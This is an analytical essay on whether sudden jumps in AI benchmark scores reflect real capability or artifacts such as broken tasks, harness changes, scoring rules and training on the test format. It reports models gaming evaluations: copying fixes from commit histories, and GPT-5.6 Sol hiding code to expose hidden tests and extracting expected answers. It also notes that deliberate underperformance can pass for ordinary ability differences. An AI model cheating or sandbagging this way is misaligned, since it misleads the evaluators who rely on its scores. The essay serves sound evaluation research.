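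To explain a jump rather than a stall, an analyst has to read successes instead of failures, especially successes on items that earlier models failed.

Three experts reviewed each task when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024, yet these faults remained. One likely reason is that a hidden requirement is hard to notice until several correct solutions have failed because of it.

### How a model can pass broken tasks

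OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were found to be broken. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed a view from the description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis or the transcripts.

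Neither review included unflagged tasks as controls. The engineers judged 87% of the flagged tasks broken, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286. The filter may have been very accurate, or reviewers who knew a task was under suspicion may have tended to find something wrong with it. Mixing in a few dozen unflagged tasks without identifying them would have helped distinguish these explanations and shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

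A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are not known to be broken by the agents' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It must have passed at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Some faults make a task easier. OpenAI found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents identified this as the fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% (about 69 tasks). Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed broken tasks whose main fault was an overly strict test or an incomplete or misleading description, at least 26 by the agents' count or 36 by the engineers'.

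A model can pass a task of that kind by guessing what the original programmers did from the style of the surrounding code, by remembering the fix from training, or by finding and copying it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The response matrix records a pass in all three cases. Guessing from the surrounding code is arguably a programming skill, but remembering the fix is a leak and copying it is a form of cheating.

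Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise. Even if the earlier model failed all 249 and the later one passed them all, those tasks would contribute only 34.1 of the 57 points, so at least 22.9 points came from tasks the engineers did not judge to be broken. Some of those points could still be artifacts, since a leaked solution also raises the score on a sound task.

### Correcting the items and rescoring

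FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much a correction can disturb a trend. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026):

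| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 203 |

Only the 203 unchanged problems allow a direct comparison between old and new scores. A chart that joined scores from the two versions would have a break in June 2026 even if nobody had released a new model.

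Corrections to this kind of benchmark should mostly raise scores. Models submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, so a wrong answer key nearly always marks a correct solution as wrong, and a model is unlikely to match the wrong number by chance. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post and a weak source, reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed much the same.

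To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a model had solved 18 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems (36%), all of them among the 31 that did not change. Removing seven problems it had failed would raise its score to 42% (18 of 43). If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, its score would reach 70% (30 of 43) with no change to the model. Rescoring saved answers would show how much of such a rise came from the new answer keys, but models would have to retry any problem whose wording changed.

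*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that if faulty items are deleted, the remaining items may differ in content and difficulty from the full set. Deleting the same number of items at random, as a comparison, accounts for sampling variation but not for that difference. According to the paper, repairing each faulty item, keeping the range of topics and retesting all the models gives stronger evidence.

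Repairs can also introduce new flaws. In an experiment from the same work, three language models rewrote items from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The share of items with at least two detected writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had new flaws. These figures are uncertain because they come from an automated checker, but they are a good reason to put repaired items through the same blind review as the originals.

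### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

Sometimes the result depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores one category of attempts. For METR (2026), that category was cheating attempts when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

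| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

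An example shows why the treatments differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, cheating in six attempts, succeeding honestly in one and failing honestly in one. Its success rate is 12.5% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the six attempts and 87.5% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all eight, discarding them leaves no data, as happened on several long tasks that were important for the estimate.

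Each treatment also makes an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes the model could have. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes the honest ones are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating is counted as failure. This is METR's usual scoring, and a jump appears only if the evaluator instead counts the cheating attempts as successes or discards them. METR also doubted that the model was far ahead of others, citing the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared. Citing the trend is circular when the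 question is whether the trend has broken, so only the other benchmarks count as separate evidence.

A better solution is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. Clearer rules might also help. METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. Either change creates a new version of the test, so older models have to repeat those tasks too.

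### Flagging faulty items from response patterns

Few teams can read thousands of items, so researchers have used the response matrix to look for faulty ones. Benchmarks commonly summarise a model by its total score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if this total contains all the information about a model's ability, the Rasch model must hold. Models that do well on one item should then tend to do well on any other. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass does not fit this pattern.

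Researchers calculated each item's average correlation with the others on nine benchmarks and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each. On the benchmark where this worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%). A news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but the paper reports it as the maximum. For comparison, an earlier review of GSM8K found faults in 88 of 997 questions, so 50 picked at random would include about four faulty ones.

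Many of the faults were in the grading. On one GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who read only the question and the answer key might see nothing wrong with the item.

Truong and colleagues also tried two other statistics, and each of the three missed some faulty items. The method worked better with more models and more developers. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most teams have run on a new benchmark.

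Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add two parameters to the item response formula:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the success rate of very weak models and d is the success rate of extremely strong ones. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models should agree with it less often, and d should be close to 0. The method fits the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flags the item if the second curve fits better.

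They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

These figures are probably somewhat too favourable. GPT-5.4 classified keys as wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. Because the method flags items where strong models disagree with the key, a mistake that strong models share would count as a success. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the results, but as Land and Bikel acknowledge, this does not rule out shared biases.

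A sound item can produce the same pattern as a faulty one. On NeQA, a test of negated questions, the answer key was right, but many larger models did worse than small ones. Changing the key because strong models disagreed with it would mark their wrong answers as correct and hide a real weakness. A sound item can also correlate poorly with the rest because it needs a skill that few otherwise strong models have. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high score on their measure as a reason to review an item, not as grounds for changing its key.

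Some faults also leave no suspicious pattern. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, generally found that leaked items were easier and separated strong from weak models less well, while items with shortcuts or writing flaws were harder and separated them better. A search for items with low discrimination would tend to miss the second group.

Items whose keys reviewers have confirmed to be wrong can help detect leaks, because a model that has never seen those keys has little reason to agree with them. On the flagged items in tests of preference between answers, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have trained on the test data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark, but they could not check because its developers have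 not released the training data. An analyst can apply the same test to a jump by counting how many of the new model's gains are on items with wrong keys. A high count is a reason to search for a leak, but the model might also have learned the same mistaken rule that produced the keys.

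## What a concentrated or broad pattern says about the cause

Under the working rule, a concentrated break suggests an artifact and a broad one suggests a real change. But all four combinations of pattern and cause occur, although the evidence is better for some than for others:

| Pattern and cause | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated artifact | A fault, a leak or outside help affects particular items | With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one puzzle game and stayed at 0% on another |
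| Broad artifact | The conditions of the test change for every item | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another |
| Concentrated real change | The model gains a skill that one family of items needs | Gemini models improved much faster on algebra problems in words than on similar problems in pictures |
| Broad real change | The model improves at something most items need | With the harness unchanged, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra |

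### A harness that helped on one game

Three of these examples come from a benchmark of puzzle games on a coloured grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game, or environment, by acting. Each environment has several levels. To score a level, the benchmark divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more within an environment, but the benchmark score is the plain average over environments, so an analyst can treat each environment as one item when dividing up a change in the score.

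The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the 25 public environments, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the TR87 environment, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On the BP35 environment, it scored 0.0% with and without the Duke harness. A 97.1-point gain on one environment would by itself add 3.9 points to an average over 25.

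The foundation does not count such gains as progress in the model, because they depend on strategies that people built into the harness. It also concludes that the gains do not carry over to environments the harness builders had not seen. The TR87 result does not fit that conclusion well. TR87 is not among the three environments the researchers started from, so the harness apparently helped on one unfamiliar game, though not on another.

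### Two scores for one model on the same day

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, which are described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both runs used the semi-private set, 55 environments that ARC Prize does not publish but does show to companies' models during testing.

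| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Fewest environments that could produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 20 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 22 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 25 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 33 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 45 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 34 |

The last column is a calculation, because ARC Prize does not release scores for individual semi-private environments. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, an archive of item-level results, notes that only the 25 public environments have individual published results. An environment's score can rise by at most 100 points. Across 55 environments, the headline rise from 62.7% to 99.9% equals about 20.5 gains of that size, so at least 21 environments must have improved. At low effort, at least 45 must have improved.

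The public environments don't reliably show how the gains were distributed. In its 2026 paper, ARC Prize describes the public set as easier than the private ones, but in its testing policy it describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one.

The model was the same in both tests, so an improvement in the model cannot explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the Provider Adapter score was higher at all six effort levels, by at least 35.9 points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so some of the unevenness in the Standard scores, such as the low score at low effort, may be noise.

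OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's test of Astra shows a large effect in the same direction.

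### What the two harnesses measure

With the Standard harness, the score depends on how well a model learns a game and how well it chooses what to write down. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, so its main difficulty with the Standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had learned. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a product can learn an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize also has a reason to keep the Standard score, which compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface.

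According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This distinction would allow the Provider Adapter and exclude a harness with hand-written game strategies.

Either score can be valid, but a trend should use the same harness throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Of that 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points come from the new model, as measured on the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from the change of harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without naming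 a harness, so plotting that column would repeat the mistake. Subtracting a fixed amount for the harness would not fix the trend, because the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on reasoning effort.

### The rise with the harness unchanged

The 54.9-point rise is the best available example of a broad, real change. It must have come from at least 31 of the 55 environments, and both models used the same harness. The environments were unpublished, which makes leaked solutions less likely. Astra also seems to have worked out the rules rather than relying on trial and error, since it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter tests at maximum effort.

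One alternative explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. There is no direct evidence of this, but ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. During one test, a Gemini 3 model used those benchmarks' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. ARC Prize designed the private environments of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, partly to make such training less useful.

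According to TNW, Astra scored the same as its predecessor on another test, Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. That index covers different kinds of work, so the result is compatible with a gain in learning new games, but it is a reason to doubt that Astra improved by a similar amount at everything.

Changing the model raised scores on at least 31 environments, and changing the harness raised them on at least 21. An analyst could not have told which change was responsible just from seeing that many environments had improved.

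### Training for the test task

Training can also produce a broad artifact. Developers may include practice questions in the format of popular benchmarks, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes these practices from leaking the test, because the model need not see the actual questions, and does not treat them as malpractice.

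They evaluated 56 base models, which have not gone through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

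They then gave every model the same extra training before retesting it. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant.

To check this interpretation, researchers compared older models with copies that had received the extra training. The copies gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, but it disappeared once both groups had trained on the same material.

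They also found evidence that memorised questions were not the main cause. Newer models at first appeared to have no unfair advantage on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, or ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. When the researchers turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple-choice items, newer models did better again. Memorising the questions would not explain why the advantage depended on the format.

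The equation uses overall scores, so it does not show which items improved. But a model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions can use that skill on every MMLU item. The gain should therefore be broad, like the gain from learning the answer format in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

On MMLU, a test of knowledge, a gain from practising on similar questions is an artifact. GSM8K is less clear, because a model that has practised on many school mathematics problems may really be better at school mathematics. Older models could catch up with a little extra training, but the newer ones may still have been better beforehand.

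Models with more training compute still scored higher after the extra training, so it did not erase every difference between models, whatever its cause. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses similar extra training on MMLU and GSM8K, but to forecast when larger models will acquire an ability that smaller ones do not yet show.

### A fall in American reading scores

Educational testers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren to track achievement over time. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) report in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that the 1986 results suggested reading had declined substantially since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. According to Education Week (1990), officials suspected an error, delayed the results and eventually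 published them without comparing them to earlier years.

The assessment itself had changed, with a new definition of the age groups and a move from testing at three points in the school year to a single period in spring (Messick, 1985, *The 1986 NAEP Design*). An expert panel blamed the fall on changes in the test's design and administration (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*), but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the decline was real.

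Item records alone might not have settled the dispute. If one group of children takes a reading test two months later in the school year than another, the extra teaching may make its results look exactly like those of a more able group on every item. Comparing the age groups does not settle it either, because a general decline in reading and a change in procedure for all three ages should both have affected 13-year-olds.

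NAEP officials arranged to test students again in 1988 to find out whether the fall was real, and *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. The cleanest design is to give the old version of a test to one random group of students and the new version to another in the same year. If the groups' scores differ by more than chance would allow, the changes to the test caused the difference.

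AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can give the same model both versions, and the first won't affect its results on the second unless someone trains the model in between. ARC Prize ran this kind of experiment when it tested Astra twice.

### One skill and a family of items

An item may require several skills, and a model that lacks one of them will usually fail the item however good it is at the rest. Suppose 40 items on a 200-item science test require reading a graph and then reasoning about it. The old and new models both reason correctly 90% of the time once they have read the graph correctly, but the old model reads 10% of the graphs correctly and the new one reads 95%. The pass rate on these items rises from 9% to about 86%. With no change on the other 160 items, the overall score rises by 15.3 points, which is the kind of jump the quantization model predicts.

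Evidence of such a jump in a real benchmark is harder to find, but Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) describe something close to it in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They wrote a 428-item test modelled on a human intelligence test and gave it to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. Two of the test's nine subtests each contain 39 algebra problems about shapes that balance on scales, described in words in one subtest and shown in pictures in the other.

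Scores on the worded problems approached mastery, while scores on the pictures rose much more slowly. The worded problems make up only 9% of the test. The researchers had written new items, so the gain is unlikely to come from a leak. But scores rose over several models, other subtests improved too, and the results do not show that a single skill was responsible.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the whole test, in which the odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for 1.5 Flash. This statistical model allows some items to be harder than others, but assumes that each new version multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item. Readers therefore need the separate subtest scores, rather than the odds ratio, to tell whether the gains were concentrated.

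### Counting by family

In the example with graphs, only one skill changed, but the g:ains look fairly broad because the effective number of gaining items is 40, a fifth of the test. An analyst can correct for this by adding up the gains within each family before applying the formula, which gives an effective number of gaining families of 1. The same correction applies to artifacts, such as when GPT-4's default answer about prime numbers switched and hundreds of items changed for that single reason.

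The choice of unit matters for ARC-AGI-3 too. Stanford AIMS Lab treats each level as a separate item. It has 117 items from the 25 public environments, after excluding 66 levels because no model reached them in the published runs. ARC Prize observes that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Understanding one game can therefore turn several levels from failures into successes. Up to six levels may have changed in the game that GPT-5.6 Sol completed after OpenAI changed the settings, but they all belong to one family.

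Families also reduce the amount of independent evidence in a test. If N items come in families of m, and the changes on two items in the same family have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent items is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between items in the same family, 200 items in 20 families of ten are equivalent to about 36 unrelated items. If an analyst wants to generalise from these families to others, the standard error of the average change is about 2.3 times as large as it would be for 200 unrelated items.

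### The working rule as a likelihood ratio

How much a concentrated pattern says about the cause depends on how often artifacts produce one and how often real changes do. Bayes' rule combines these frequencies with what the analyst believed beforehand:

odds of an artifact afterwards = odds beforehand × P(concentrated | artifact) / P(concentrated | real change)

The likelihood ratio is the share of artifacts that produce a given pattern divided by the share of real changes that produce it. Suppose 70% of artifacts and 20% of real changes produce a concentrated break, and the rest produce a broad one. The ratio for a concentrated break is then 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If the analyst initially gave an artifact a probability of 0.3, the odds were 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A concentrated break raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 0.6. A broad break has a ratio of 0.3/0.8 and lowers the probability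 to about 0.14.

These figures are only illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with other values. The starting probability is still 0.3 in every row:

| Artifacts that are concentrated | Real changes that are concentrated | Probability of an artifact after a concentrated break | After a broad break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
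| 40% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The starting probability also matters. With the original ratio of 3.5, a concentrated break raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.28, or from 0.5 to 0.78.

The documented cases suggest that 70% and 20% are too favourable to the rule. Harnesses, training for a question format and all-or-nothing scoring can all produce broad artifacts, and one new skill can produce a concentrated real change. These cases are not a random sample of trend breaks, so we can't estimate the correct percentages from them. But if the true values are closer to 50% and 40%, the pattern should barely change an analyst's belief about the cause.

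The estimate is more useful if it separates two kinds of artifact. Suppose half of the initial 30% chance of an artifact comes from faults or leaks in particular items, which produce a concentrated break 90% of the time. The other half comes from changes in the test conditions, which produce a concentrated break only 20% of the time, as real changes do. A broad break then has a 19% chance of being an artifact. If the analyst confirms that the harness, prompts and scoring rules were the same for both models, that chance falls to about 3%. For a concentrated break, the same check lowers the chance only from 54% to 49%, so the analyst needs to inspect the items.

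This calculation leaves out training for the test task, which can raise scores broadly even if the conditions stay the same. It also leaves out deliberate underperformance on every item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows that such underperformance can look like an ordinary difference in ability.

### Observations that separate the four cases

Some further tests have different expected results in the four cases:

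| Test | Concentrated artifact | Broad artifact | Concentrated real change | Broad real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old model under the new conditions | A few items change if the harness is the cause | Most of the break appears if the conditions are the cause | No change | No change |
| Write new items of the same kind | A gain from faults or leaks disappears | The gain usually remains | The gain remains in that family | The gain remains |
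| Test the same skill in a different format | Little or no gain | A gain from learning the format disappears | A gain where the skill is needed | A gain on most items |

New items are a good way to detect leaks but not training for a format, because a model that has practised multiple-choice questions will also do better on new ones. Rerunning the old model would not detect this training either, since the difference is in how the new model was trained, not in the test conditions. An analyst who suspects such training can change the format or, if the models are open, give both models the same extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

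A single test of this kind can outweigh the evidence from concentration. Suppose a gain survives on new items in 80% of real changes and 20% of artifacts. If the analyst puts the probability of an artifact at 0.6 after seeing a concentrated break, and the gain then survives on new items, the odds of an artifact fall from 1.5 to 0.375 and the probability falls to 0.27.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two observations are independent once the cause is known. That is doubtful here, because the artifacts that persist on new items are mostly broad ones, such as a change of harness. If only 5% of concentrated artifacts would persist, the probability of an artifact falls to about 0.09.
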